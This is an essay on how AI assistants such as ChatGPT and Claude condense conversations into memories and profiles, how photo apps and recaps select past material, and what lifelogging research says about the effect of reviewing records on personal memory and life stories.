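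A gender transition can change the name and appearance others know someone by, so old records may cause trouble even if that person has made peace with them. In *Digital Footprints and Changing Networks During Online Identity Transitions*, Haimson, Brubaker and colleagues (2016) analysed open-ended survey answers from 283 transgender people who had transitioned while active on Facebook. Old material was particularly challenging for those who wanted to delete it, hide it or separate themselves from it. This supports Mayer-Schönberger's point about how other people see us. A new colleague who scrolls back to an old profile photo may start to see a trans woman as someone she no longer is, whatever story she tells about herself.

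Yet some trans people deliberately create a detailed record of the same period. For *Social Media as Social Transition Machinery*, Haimson (2018) studied 240 Tumblr blogs documenting people's transitions and interviewed 20 trans bloggers. He treats transition as what the ethnographer Arnold van Gennep called a liminal period, the stage between leaving one social position and settling into another. A blog from that stage preserves the change as it happened, which before and after photos can't do. Haimson recruited people who blogged, so his study can't show how many trans people want such a record. But it suggests that a single expiry date for everything from those years would suit some of them badly.

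Being able to choose who sees a record may help more. *Social Media's Role During Identity Changes Related to Major Life Events* (Corvite, Zhang and Haimson, 2022) found that being able to edit content and control who sees it can make identity changes easier. A trans woman could share childhood photos with her sister and hide them from her coworkers. Retention rules alone don't allow this, because they only govern what stays in a record.

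With an assistant, she may be the only person who sees the record, so she is more likely to care about when the assistant brings it up. OpenAI lets users tell ChatGPT which topics to raise and when. She could leave her school years in its memory and ask it not to mention them unless she does, but she would be relying on the model to follow that instruction every time.

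## How an assistant condenses conversations into a description of the user

A language model doesn't retain anything from earlier conversations. If ChatGPT takes into account that someone is vegetarian, software has added that fact as text to the person's new question. Including all of someone's old chats would usually take up too much space and cost too much, so assistants work from a condensed version. In Garimella's collection of donated ChatGPT data, people with saved memories had about 16 on average, each a short note.

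### From a message to a stored fact

The companies behind the big assistants describe this process only in outline, but *Memoria* (Sarin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of a smaller memory system. The team built it at the investment company BlackRock, and developers can add it to their own chatbots. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that uses Memoria, "I might give up the cello, I never have time to practise."

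1. Trigger: Memoria doesn't wait for a cue. It processes this message like any other.
2. Extraction: A language model reduces the message to facts with three parts (a subject, a relation and an object), such as "user, plays, cello".
3. Storage: The software saves each fact with the date and the original sentence. It also saves a numerical version, which lets it search by meaning rather than by exact words.
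4. Synthesis: The model writes a short summary of the conversation so far, using both her messages and the chatbot's replies.
5. Updating: With each new message, the model revises the summary and adds any new facts. Old facts stay in the database, but they count for less and less as they age.
6. Insertion: When she starts a new conversation, the software looks for stored facts that are close in meaning to her new message, favours the recent ones, and adds them to the text the model reads.

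A three-part fact has no obvious place for the word "might." The summary of the conversation could have included it, but Memoria doesn't carry that summary over into a new conversation. The original sentence is still in the database, but the model is normally given only the fact. If she asks about concert tickets a month later, the chatbot may treat her as a keen cellist or as someone who has quit, depending on which fact the first model wrote.

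Memoria takes its facts only from what the user types, so the chatbot's own remarks don't become facts about her. In September 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found that ChatGPT also left its own replies out of what it carried into new chats. This made him less worried that mistakes in one conversation would spread to the next.

Leaving out the assistant's replies doesn't fully keep its suggestions out of the description, because people repeat what a chatbot tells them. If an assistant suggests to Nadia that she is burnt out and she types "yes, burnout, that's it", the word is now in her own message. Leaving out the replies can also make a user's message impossible to understand, as with "no, the opposite" when the question before it is missing.

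### ChatGPT's three versions

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's saved memories, introduced in 2024, relied heavily on strong cues, such as a user typing "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI compares the experience to talking to someone who took a few notes but forgot everything else.

Separate notes can also conflict. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user whose memories include both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". OpenAI calls these contradictory, and they are for anyone planning next week's exercise. Both can fit in the same life story, since people sprain their ankles while training for marathons, but the list doesn't show which came first or whether the injury ended the training.

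In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of background synthesis, or "dreaming". It reviews past chats without waiting for a cue, so it can pick up things that people mention in passing. For a year it ran alongside the saved memories, and OpenAI admits that it was never good enough to replace them. The June 2026 version is meant to work without them. It also changes the Singapore trip to the past tense once the trip is over.

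The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile with sections for subjects such as work, hobbies and travel. These sections help an assistant quickly find someone's dietary preferences when they ask about restaurants, but they suit a life story less well. Someone might give up a job because of illness, then volunteer at a hospital and meet their husband there. A profile could put the job under work and the volunteering under hobbies, and lose the connection between them.

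Background synthesis can also produce a claim that no single chat contained, because it draws on many chats at once. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as other possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region.

Users can read a summary of ChatGPT's memory, but according to the help page, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, that don't suit a summary, or that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A user who finds no errors in the summary therefore can't be sure that everything in the memory is right.

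### Claude's separate topics

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction with its assistant, Claude. Claude's first version of memory condensed a user's chats into a single running summary. It became available to all users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, that version updated the summary every 24 hours, and some business customers still have it. For everyone else, Claude now saves individual topics during the conversation.

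| System | When it writes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories (2024) | During a chat | A list of short notes |
| ChatGPT, first background synthesis (2025) | In the background | Extra context from past chats, used alongside the notes |
| ChatGPT, current version (2026) | In the background | A prose profile sorted by subject |
| Claude, earlier version | Every 24 hours | One summary covering many chats |
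| Claude, current version | During a chat | A set of separate topics |

With separate topics, Claude can use a change the user mentions, such as a moved deadline, in the next conversation rather than only after a daily update. Anthropic also says that users can see everything Claude remembers by opening the topics one by one. But no background process combines the topics, so any connection between them must already be recorded in one of them, or the model has to work it out again in each new chat.

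Claude also leaves some subjects out by design. Unless the user changes a setting, it doesn't store information about topics such as health, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. It never stores criminal history or immigration status, even on request. There are good privacy reasons for this, but the turning points in people's lives often involve these subjects. A man who went to prison at 25 and now runs a plumbing business might tell his life as a redemption story. Claude can remember the business but not the prison sentence, so it would describe a successful tradesman and leave out the past he overcame.

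Claude shows a notice each time it saves something about the subjects that users can switch on. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that the journalist David Gewirtz doubts repeated warnings will reassure someone who wants help with a problem. That person might also stop mentioning the problem, which would then be missing from both the chats and the memory.

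### An invented year in five lines

Derek, a fictional 46-year-old warehouse supervisor, has ten conversations over one year with an assistant that uses background synthesis. The table shows what he types and what the assistant might do with it.

| Month | What Derek typed | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| January | He wants a polite way to skip his brother's birthday because he is exhausted | Becomes part of a trait |
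| February | He asks for a beginner's running plan | Becomes a habit |
| March | "Is it normal to forget words at 46? I've slept badly all week" | Loses the bad week |
| April | He asks for jokes to put in his daughter's lunchbox | Vanishes |
| June | He has to turn down a wedding because his daughter is having an operation | Becomes part of a trait, and the operation vanishes |
| July | He compares evening courses in bookkeeping: "maybe, I don't know" | Loses its date and its doubt |
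| September | His warehouse is closing, and he asks about redundancy pay | Stays |
| October | He wants help with a covering letter for a bookkeeping job | Stays |
| November | He tells the assistant to stop padding its answers | Stays, as a preference |
| December | He scales up a stew for thirty people, because it is his turn to host again | Vanishes |

At the end of the year, the assistant's summary of Derek reads:

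- Derek was a warehouse supervisor and turned to bookkeeping after losing his job.
- He is a runner.
- He tends to avoid large social gatherings.
- He is concerned about memory problems.
- He prefers short, direct answers.

Every line is based on something Derek typed, and the last one is right. The line about gatherings comes from two refusals, one because he was tired and one because his daughter was in hospital. The December conversation would have counted against that line, since a man who regularly cooks for thirty people doesn't sound shy of company. But the conversation looked like a question about quantities of lentils, which an assistant has little reason to remember. People also connect events to traits, like the student who blamed a failed test on always studying late, but Derek knows why he missed the wedding and the assistant doesn't.

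The line about running describes a plan as a habit. He may have gone out twice, or never. The line about memory records a real worry but leaves out the likely explanation he gave in the same message, and a year later he may not remember having asked.

The first line of the summary changes his story the most. Derek looked at bookkeeping courses in July, two months before he asked about redundancy pay. With the dates included, he could say that he was already thinking about a change when the warehouse closed. The summary presents bookkeeping as his response to bad luck. That story is also respectable and may be true, since he wrote "maybe" in July and may have given up the idea until he needed it. But the summary gives only this version, without showing him that another is possible.

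The summary doesn't mention Derek's daughter. Her operation may have been the most important day of his year, but he mentioned it to the assistant only as a reason for missing a wedding. When he reads the summary, he will probably notice that it makes him sound like more of a runner than he is. The omission of his daughter is easier to overlook because there is no false statement for him to notice.

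A real system might handle these ten conversations better or worse.

### What OpenAI's scores cover

OpenAI tests its memory system for three things. For recall, the model has to use the right facts from what the user said earlier to answer a question, such as which flash equipment would fit their underwater camera. For preferences, its suggestions have to fit the user's known preferences, such as vegetarian meals for a vegetarian. To test whether the memory is current, OpenAI uses questions whose correct answers change over time.

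All three scores have risen in OpenAI's tests of its own product, according to The Decoder. Recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. The newest system still fails about one in six recall questions and one in four time-sensitive questions.

None of them measures whether a summary is a fair account of a life. Derek's summary could do well on all three even if it left out that he has a daughter. An assistant using it would still identify his old job, keep its answers short and take into account that he no longer works at the warehouse.

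To test whether a summary is fair, researchers would have to ask people like Derek what had mattered in their year, then check how much of it the summary includes and in what order. They would have no single right answer to score against, because Derek might describe the year one way in January and another way after five happy years as a bookkeeper. But he could still point out missing events and any claims about him that are worded more confidently than he would word them.

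### What ChatGPT saved about real users

Two studies have looked at the notes that ChatGPT saved about real people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, who requested copies of their data under European data protection law and then donated them. Most were from Europe or the United States. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, with 2,050 entries in total. The team studied ChatGPT partly because it had memory before rivals such as Google's Gemini and Claude.

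The logs record when ChatGPT wrote a note and which message came just before it. Even in the conversations that produced memories, only about one message in eleven led to a note.

#### Who asked for the notes

Dash and colleagues report that ChatGPT created 96% of the memories unilaterally. They searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". They found such phrases in 84 cases, about 4%, and counted the rest as ChatGPT's own decision.

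A keyword search can miss a request to remember something, such as "keep in mind that I'm allergic to nuts", and count an unrelated question, such as "how do I save this file?" Dash and colleagues give only English examples of their search terms, but 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages. The search may therefore have missed requests to ChatGPT in German or Italian.

In Garimella's larger collection, an even smaller share of memories, 0.6%, showed signs of a request. He looked for those signs in the memories themselves, not in the messages that led to them, so the two figures measure different things. Still, both would have to be very wrong for requests to be common. Neither figure fits The Decoder's statement that the original feature saved only what users explicitly asked it to save. OpenAI's "strong cues" may have included any clear statement users made about themselves. Dash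 and colleagues reproduce an example from OpenAI's help page in which ChatGPT saves a memory after a user writes that they prefer work-life balance.

Unrequested notes mean that ChatGPT mostly chose what to record, and that most of these people had never deliberately decided what a description of them should include. People who hate repeating themselves may still be glad to have the notes.

#### What the notes are about

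Dash and colleagues found psychological content in 52% of the memories. They asked GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to label each memory using seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, beliefs and desires. Desires appeared in 73% of the memories with psychological content. They were defined as anything a person wants or prefers, so a memory could count as psychological without being intimate, such as a note that someone wants shorter emails. Emotions appeared in 14% of the memories with psychological content, or about 7% of all memories. One of these described a user who felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

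Two of the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand and agreed with the model 93% of the time on average. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy for rare categories. For example, only about 1% of the memories involved understanding non-literal language, so a model that never used that label would still be right 99% of the time. The labels for personal data are less reliable. GPT-4o found personal data such as names in 28% of the memories, but on a sample of 100 it agreed with the researchers only 74% of the time.

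Garimella's results also suggest that most notes are ordinary. About 65% of the notes in his sample held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Details about a user's family, such as marital status or children, appeared in 3.7%, and 5.8% identified someone other than the user. So the notes contain little about the friends and relatives who fill most people's life stories. People may not talk to ChatGPT about their families much, but the notes would look the same if they did and ChatGPT left those details out. His figures come from a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed.

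Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT kept far more about users' goals and plans, which tend to last, than about their passing feelings. They compare what it kept to what personality psychologists call characteristic adaptations, which include a person's goals and ways of pursuing them. McAdams, whose work they draw on, treats the life story as a further level of personality. A one-line note can record the goal of changing careers, but it rarely has room for the parts that belong to the life story, such as why the person wants to change and what they tried before.

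#### Whether the notes are true

The claim that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded" in what users said should be read with caution, because 84% is the average share of words in each memory that Dash and colleagues also found in the user's history. That history included earlier memories, which ChatGPT had written. The average fell to 63% when they compared each memory only with what the user had typed in the same conversation, and to 47% when they compared it only with the single message before the memory.

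Matching words also don't guarantee a matching meaning. All the words in "want to be a lawyer" appear in "I don't think I want to be a lawyer any more". An accurate paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original, so the measure can underrate a description as well as overrate it.

Their second method is more convincing. They gave GPT-4o the user's history and asked whether each memory followed from it. GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as stating or paraphrasing the history and another 14% as logical inferences from it. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%. Some of these were probably accurate, because ChatGPT had taken them from an uploaded file that GPT-4o didn't have access to. Others inferred slightly more than the history supported. One user had typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the memory recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That's a reasonable guess, but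 the user could have been choosing a present for someone else.

Most of the notes seem to reflect what people typed, but accurate notes can still leave out most of a person's life. Dash and colleagues have some evidence on what ChatGPT passed over, though they collected it to study privacy. They trained other language models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and ran them on thousands of messages, including many that had produced no memory. They then matched each imitation note with the most similar real one and measured the difference between them on a scale where 0 means identical. The average difference was about 0.46. When they matched each real note with the most similar imitation, the average was only about 0.1.

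The messages ChatGPT passed over therefore contained a good deal that its notes didn't. The imitations also had slightly more psychological content, at 55% to 59% compared with 52% for the real notes. This is some evidence that ChatGPT saved only a partial picture of what people had told it, even though most of the individual notes were sound. It doesn't show that ChatGPT left out anything important, because the imitation models matched its real notes only roughly, and notes on every message would include plenty of trivia.

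Both studies looked at saved memories, so they can't show how accurate the newer synthesized profiles are. Researchers can check a saved memory against the message that prompted it, but a profile statement like "he tends to avoid large social gatherings" may draw on two chats six months apart. To check that statement, they would need to know which chats the system used and which relevant ones it left out.

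### When the history gets longer

Longer histories may cause a different kind of error. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on invented users whose circumstances change over 25 sessions. Many tasks require an assistant to combine a fact about the user with knowledge of how to act. For example, it might need to know both that a person called Maya now eats differently and how the user normally posts updates on Slack, a workplace messaging app. Later requests leave these details out, so the assistant has to find them in its memory.

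Qin and colleagues' own system did best, completing about 41% of the sessions successfully, while the memory built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, completed about 21%. Most failures involved the connections between memories. A system could store the right facts and still lose track of how they belonged together. These failures rose from 59.8% of the total in early sessions to 72.9% in late ones.

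The test used office tasks and errands with scripted users, and its figures are shares of the failures, not failure rates. It would be a stretch to assume the same percentages for life stories. But a story depends on connections even more than an errand does. If an assistant kept Derek's evening courses and his redundancy but lost their order, it could only guess whether he had chosen to leave the warehouse or been forced out.

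## How a system chooses which past to bring back

An assistant can store a fact about Derek for years without it affecting the story he tells about himself. The fact starts to matter when it comes back to him. He might search for it, a system might show it to him unprompted, or an assistant might work it into a reply, sometimes without his noticing.

### Searches, reminders and replies

Searching leaves most of the choice to the person. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* describes a January 2026 update that made ChatGPT better at finding details in old chats and listing those chats as sources. Derek could ask when he first mentioned bookkeeping and open the July chat to check, but he would have to suspect that there was something to find.

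How the software searches also matters. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) tested memory systems on questions about research papers. On a set of papers full of distinctive names, adding ordinary keyword matching to a search by meaning helped more than anything else the researchers tried. Personal records are full of names too. The paper also describes Zep, which stores when each fact became true and when it stopped being true, so it can still retrieve where someone lived in February after they have moved.

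A pushed item arrives whether or not the person was thinking about that part of their life. Photo apps have pushed items for years, and assistants are starting to. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, some American subscribers began to get texts in October 2026 from their "dots", always-on agents in ChatGPT that send updates the subscriber may find relevant.

Using a memory in a reply can be very helpful. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that Wadsworth Kaplan of OpenAI asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT added a fifth based on lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. Axios adds that a chatbot bringing up old conversations can be unsettling.

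Such replies can also describe people to themselves in passing. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore, and the reply mentions that the user dislikes cramped solo seating and has an "unusually strict" need for air conditioning.

Other uses of memory are harder to see. For instance, ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search. Some replies have a Sources list below them showing chats, files or emails that contributed, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor. VentureBeat raised the same limitation when the feature came out.

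### Choosing by date and by picture

The simplest way to choose which memories to push is by date. Timehop, an app from 2011, shows people what they posted or photographed on the same day in earlier years, and Facebook added a similar feature, On This Day, in 2015. This rule can bring back anything from a sandwich to a funeral. It suits events that happened on a single day, such as a wedding. Nadia lost interest in law over several years, so that change has no anniversary.

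Apple's and Google's photo apps also group pictures by the people, places and things in them, and turn some of the groups into montages with music. *Narrative Railroading* (Osler, 2024) draws on Jacobsen's argument that Apple's version gives photos a story-like order and an emotional tone. The software can detect a smile or a beach, but people also smile for cameras on bad days. In her later chapter, Osler suggests that an app may leave out pictures the owner might not want to remember, such as those with angry faces. If so, a collection that already has more parties than funerals would look even happier.

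### A score for ranking memories

An assistant answering a question needs something more specific than a date or a smile. Many systems rank stored memories with a formula from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model to run the characters in a simulated village. Each character built up more memories than the model could read at once, so the software gave every memory a score and passed on the highest:

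score = (w₁ × recency) + (w₂ × importance) + (w₃ × relevance)

A memory's recency score falls by 0.5% for every hour of village time since the software last retrieved it, so the score halves in just under six days. The language model scores importance by rating how poignant the memory is, from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a breakup or a college acceptance). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software rescales each score so that the lowest-scoring memory gets 0 and the highest-scoring gets 1. It then multiplies each score by its weight (the three w's) and adds the results. Park and colleagues set every weight to 1.

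Sheverev and colleagues write that most memory systems that retrieve stored items still use this score, and that later designs mostly refine or replace one part of it.

Suppose Derek gets a bookkeeping job. On 10 January he asks his assistant to help him introduce himself to his new colleagues, and this time the assistant has kept three memories that his summary left out or blurred. The numbers in the table are invented. The recency score falls by 0.5% per day rather than per hour, because at the hourly rate even a month-old memory would score almost zero.

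| | Stew for thirty people | Bookkeeping courses | Daughter's operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in days | 30 | 180 | 210 |
| Recency before rescaling | 0.860 | 0.406 | 0.349 |
| Importance rating | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Relevance before rescaling | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Rescaled recency | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Rescaled importance | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Rescaled relevance | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Score, all weights 1 | 1.20 | **1.54** | 1.00 |
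| Score, importance weight 3 | 1.20 | 2.40 | **3.00** |
| Score, recency weight 3 | **3.20** | 1.76 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, the memory of the courses scores highest, and the draft might begin by saying that Derek had been thinking about bookkeeping since the summer, before his warehouse closed. If importance counts three times as much, the operation scores highest, and the draft might introduce him as a father whose family has had a hard year. If recency counts three times as much, it might introduce him as the man who cooks for a crowd. All three introductions would be true. The weights would matter less if the assistant had room for all three memories, but after several years of chats it would have far more than three to choose from.

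The model rates a memory's importance only once, when the software first stores it, and this is a weakness for life stories. In July the courses were a "maybe". Now they look like the start of a career, but their rating is still 5. As with memories that fade, a memory also counts as recent again each time it is retrieved, so if the system retrieves the memory of the operation in January, that memory will have an advantage in February.

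Ranking events separately can also give too much weight to whatever happens often. In *Generative Agents*, a user asks Klaus, a student character, which person he knows he would choose to spend an hour with. When the software could draw only on single observations, Klaus picked his neighbour Wolfgang because they had crossed paths most often, though only ever in passing. Park and colleagues then had the model periodically draw general conclusions from groups of memories, such as that Klaus was passionate about research. With these conclusions available, Klaus chose Maria, who also did research.

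Developers set the weights to suit the job. *UXAgent* (2025), a system that simulates people testing websites, emphasizes recency for quick actions and relevance for slower reasoning. The right weights for helping someone describe their life are much less clear.

OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether ChatGPT uses a score like this, and it gives no weights. It says only that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response, rather than searching a user's history every time. When chiemi_baba asked about this on OpenAI's forum, in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, someone replied with a link to the memory FAQ and their own understanding of it. So if Derek's introduction leaves out his daughter, he can't easily tell whether ChatGPT never stored the operation or stored it and didn't retrieve it.

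### Eric Meyer's year

According to Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook's 2014 Year in Review app loaded each user's most popular photos into a collection they could edit and share. Eric Meyer, a web consultant, had avoided making one. His six-year-old daughter, Rebecca, had died of brain cancer in June.

On Christmas Eve, Facebook showed Eric Meyer an advertisement for its Year in Review app, with a photo of his late daughter, Rebecca, and the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" Meyer wrote in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (2014) that the advertisement kept coming back with different party backgrounds. He could hide it through a drop-down menu, but he thought many people wouldn't know that. He didn't believe anyone had meant to hurt him. The code worked for most people, but software can't easily distinguish funny pictures with many Likes from heartbreaking ones. PBS's *Facebook's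 inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014) also noted that Facebook used engagement to choose posts. SFist (2014) reported that Facebook apologized to Meyer.

A commenter on Meyer's post suggested a filter that would exclude any photo if at least a tenth of its comments included words like "sorry" or "condolences". The filter might well have spared Meyer, but other comments show why someone might want a loss included. One person's mother had died in February, but their review began in April or May, with no way to add the earlier months. They felt that Facebook had erased their loss. Another person's review began and ended with pictures of them with their father, who had died that year. It hurt, but they posted it because it was a way to share the reality. The filter might have removed those pictures.

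Meyer proposed that Facebook ask users whether they wanted a preview, show no pictures until they said yes, and let anyone who said no choose never to hear about it again. Facebook would then not need software that guesses what a photo means to its owner.

Platforms mostly added controls that users have to set themselves. Later in 2015, Facebook let users exclude people and dates from On This Day, and Apple's and Google's photo apps now have similar options. These help someone who is tired of seeing an ex, but they are harder on a bereaved parent, who has to open a menu and pick out the child's face. The exclusions also apply on both good days and bad ones. Another of Meyer's readers kept seeing a photo of their late parents at a party, just after a waltz, and called it "A picture I want to keep, when I want to go looking for it."

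### "Don't bring up Stan again"

People can give an assistant this kind of instruction in ordinary words. OpenAI says ChatGPT should follow an instruction such as "don't bring up Stan again". ChatGPT's memory summary also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces future references to something without deleting the original chat or file. To follow the instruction about Stan, the system has to keep some record of him, or at least of his name.

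An assistant that stops mentioning Stan could still use what it knows about him, for example by steering the user away from Stan's favourite pub. OpenAI says that users can also tell ChatGPT not to use a piece of information, but someone who has just fallen out with Stan may not think to ask for both.

Suppose the user ran a café with Stan for six years and, long after the quarrel, asks for help writing about that time. The assistant can leave out Stan, who was half the business, or it can break the instruction. A friend would probably ask whether it was all right to talk about Stan now. An assistant could do the same, though asking would also bring him up.

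### Yearly recaps and listener types

A yearly recap selects items from a whole year and often adds a description of the person. On The Society Pages, a writer reported that their 2014 Facebook review was mostly makeup selfies and left out much of what they had done and said on the site that mattered to them. One of Meyer's readers deliberately posted few photos of outings, and their recap showed a year of eating out but none of their surgeries or hospital stays.

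Spotify's recap also gives people a "listening personality", such as The Connoisseur or The Time Traveller, which turns a count of songs into a statement about character. A father who has played the same lullabies every night since March may get a type that reflects his baby's needs more than his own taste. Osler objects that these features promise something personal but sort everyone into a small set of categories. Platforms also use what they infer about people to recommend more of the same. In Osler's example, TikTok shows her more pottery videos after she watches some, and a passing interest may start to feel like a key part of who she is.

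In December 2025 OpenAI released its own recap, Your Year with ChatGPT, which gave users a poem, a picture and awards based on how they had used the assistant. A recap made from chats covers the parts of the year a person asked for help with, so Derek's might feature lentils and running plans.

These recaps are at least easy to recognize as partial. Most people know that Spotify only has data on their listening, and Derek would probably laugh at the lentils. It may be harder for people to recognize that something is partial when it looks like a record of their family.

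### Narrative railroading

Players of video games and role-playing games are railroaded when the design forces them down one storyline. Osler uses the term "narrative railroading" for something similar in life, when people or things around someone narrow the stories that person can tell about themselves, whether or not anyone intends it. Everyone borrows stories from their culture, so everyone is railroaded to some degree, but she is mainly interested in cases where one version of the story becomes very hard to avoid.

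Osler builds on the philosopher Peter Goldie, who says that people make a narrative by selecting material, organizing it, and colouring it with emotion and judgment. A photo montage can do some of each before the owner has thought about it. In Osler's example, her phone shows her a collection called "Summer 2017" from a past relationship. The arguments and pointed silences are missing, so she may start to regret the breakup and blame herself for it. Bortolan is more optimistic about digital records, partly because people still have a lot of control over what they put in them. Osler replies that this underrates how much the software does with the material afterwards. She may have taken every photo from that summer herself, but she didn't choose their order or when they came back.

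Osler's stronger worry is that a montage could make someone doubt their own memory. She imagines a person who remembers an abusive relationship while their phone keeps presenting it as a story of love and care. She compares this to what the philosopher Regina Fabry calls narrative gaslighting, in which one person undermines another's confidence in their ability to give a reliable account of their own life, though in Osler's example the doubt comes from a phone rather than a person.

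This is plausible for someone who is already unsure, especially if their partner used to tell them they were exaggerating. The pictures are real, and the person may have no record of the bad evenings. But they know that couples rarely photograph their fights, and a cheerful montage might simply make them angry with the phone. Osler grants that people can resist railroading, and are more likely to when they distrust the source or its story conflicts with others they hold about themselves. She also grants that it can be hard to say what counts as harm. For example, a fitness app might give someone a flattering but incomplete picture of their health that makes them happier and more active.

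She supports both worries with examples and philosophical argument, not measurements. The accounts from 2014 show that software can present a year very differently from how the person who lived it sees it, but they don't show that this changed anyone's story. Meyer knew what kind of year he had had, and the writer on The Society Pages looked at the selfies and mostly thought "huh". But anyone who quietly accepted an inaccurate recap would have had no reason to write a blog post about it, so these accounts can't show how often that happens.

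An experiment could test whether a montage changes the story people tell about a past relationship or how much they trust that story. Researchers might ask people to tell the story and say how sure they are of it, then show some of them a montage and others the same photos in a random order without music. The second group would need to see the photos because reviewing photos can itself affect memory. If, a month later, the montage group told a warmer story or trusted their own account less than the other group did, that would support Osler.

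The same test would be harder to run on an assistant's replies. Someone watching a montage can tell it is a selection and can open the full album to see what it left out. Derek sees only one introduction, written around whichever memory the assistant retrieved first. He will probably change it if it opens with the stew, but if it opens with the evening courses, he may decide that it sounds right and never wonder what else it could have included.

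## What reviewing a record does to a person's own memory

Suppose Nadia's phone keeps showing her pictures of the same few late nights at the law firm. The pictures may affect what she remembers months later, when someone asks why she left and she has no record in front of her. Psychologists have tested this mostly with wearable cameras, often on students. Reviewing a record usually helps people remember what is in it. In some experiments, people also remembered less of what the review left out, or remembered things they never saw.

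### Remembering and knowing

In *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?* (2007), Abigail Sellen and several colleagues tested SenseCam on 19 undergraduates. The students wore the camera for eight hours on each of two days. Some days later, they had two minutes to write down what happened during one morning or afternoon. They then put ten of their own pictures from that half-day in order and had two more minutes to add anything else. They repeated the test for two days when they hadn't worn the camera, this time ordering another student's pictures.

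Students recalled more additional events after seeing their own pictures than after seeing someone else's. For each event, they marked whether they remembered it, meaning they could picture themselves back in the scene, or only knew it had happened. A student might know she had a music lesson, for example, only because she always had one on Tuesdays.

After four months, the pictures still helped students work out what they must have done, about as well as they had after three days. The pictures also helped students recollect events, but this effect seemed to fade along with ordinary memory. Only ten students returned for the four-month test, and the decline fell just short of statistical significance. If the trend holds over longer periods, someone who looks through a lifelog from twenty years ago may learn a lot about what she did without feeling that she remembers it. She could still use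 those facts in her life story, as people do with what their parents tell them about their early childhood.

The students had also taken some pictures themselves by pressing a button. Sellen and colleagues expected these to bring back more than the automatic ones, but they brought back less. One possible reason is that people take pictures during events they would remember anyway. If so, a photo app that draws only on deliberate photos may mostly remind people of things they hadn't forgotten.

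The researchers couldn't check whether the events students reported had really happened. Wearing a strange device also made the days more memorable. After four months, students could recall almost nothing from the ordinary days without help, but they still remembered something from the SenseCam days, partly because people had commented on the camera.

*Memory for staged events* avoids the first problem because the researchers arranged the events. Two weeks later, both younger and older adults recalled more details after viewing SenseCam pictures than after thinking about the event. The older adults gained about as much as the younger ones but recalled less overall.

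### Reviewing the day each evening

A picture may help someone remember only while she is looking at it. To find out whether review has a lasting effect, researchers have to let people review some days and not others, then test their memory later. In *The Effects of End-of-Day Picture Review and a Sensor-based Picture Capture Procedure*, Finley, Brewer and Benjamin (2011) had undergraduates wear a SenseCam for five days. On two of the evenings, the students looked through a random selection of that day's pictures. The researchers tested their memory one, three and eight weeks later.

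The two most useful of the six memory measures were a rating of how well students recognized a picture and how much they could recall when a picture prompted them. Students did better on both for the days they had reviewed. This is better evidence of a lasting benefit than Sellen's experiment because the students wore the camera on all five days, though a longer account isn't necessarily a more accurate one. Whether a sensor or a timer triggered a picture made little difference.

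Chow and Rissman (2017) reviewed the research on wearable cameras and report that looking through the pictures from time to time improves autobiographical memory. In *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and quality of life*, Browne, Berry and colleagues studied one patient who had trouble retrieving memories. After reviewing pictures of recent events over two weeks, the patient recalled twice as many details six months later as with a written diary. The result is impressive but comes from a single person, and pictures taken automatically all day contain details that few people would write down.

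Researchers also mean different things when they say that SenseCam helps memory. In *Benefits of SenseCam review on neuropsychological test performance*, healthy adults scored higher on most cognitive tests right after reviewing SenseCam pictures than after reading their diaries. The pictures may have left them more alert, and the scores are little evidence of how well they remember their lives. *A critical review of the effects of wearable cameras on memory* points out that few studies have focused on recollection, the feeling of being back in the event.

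### Replaying short clips

HippoCamera is a smartphone app named after the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory. Users record a short video of something they want to remember and describe it aloud. The app speeds up the video, and they replay the result regularly over the following weeks.

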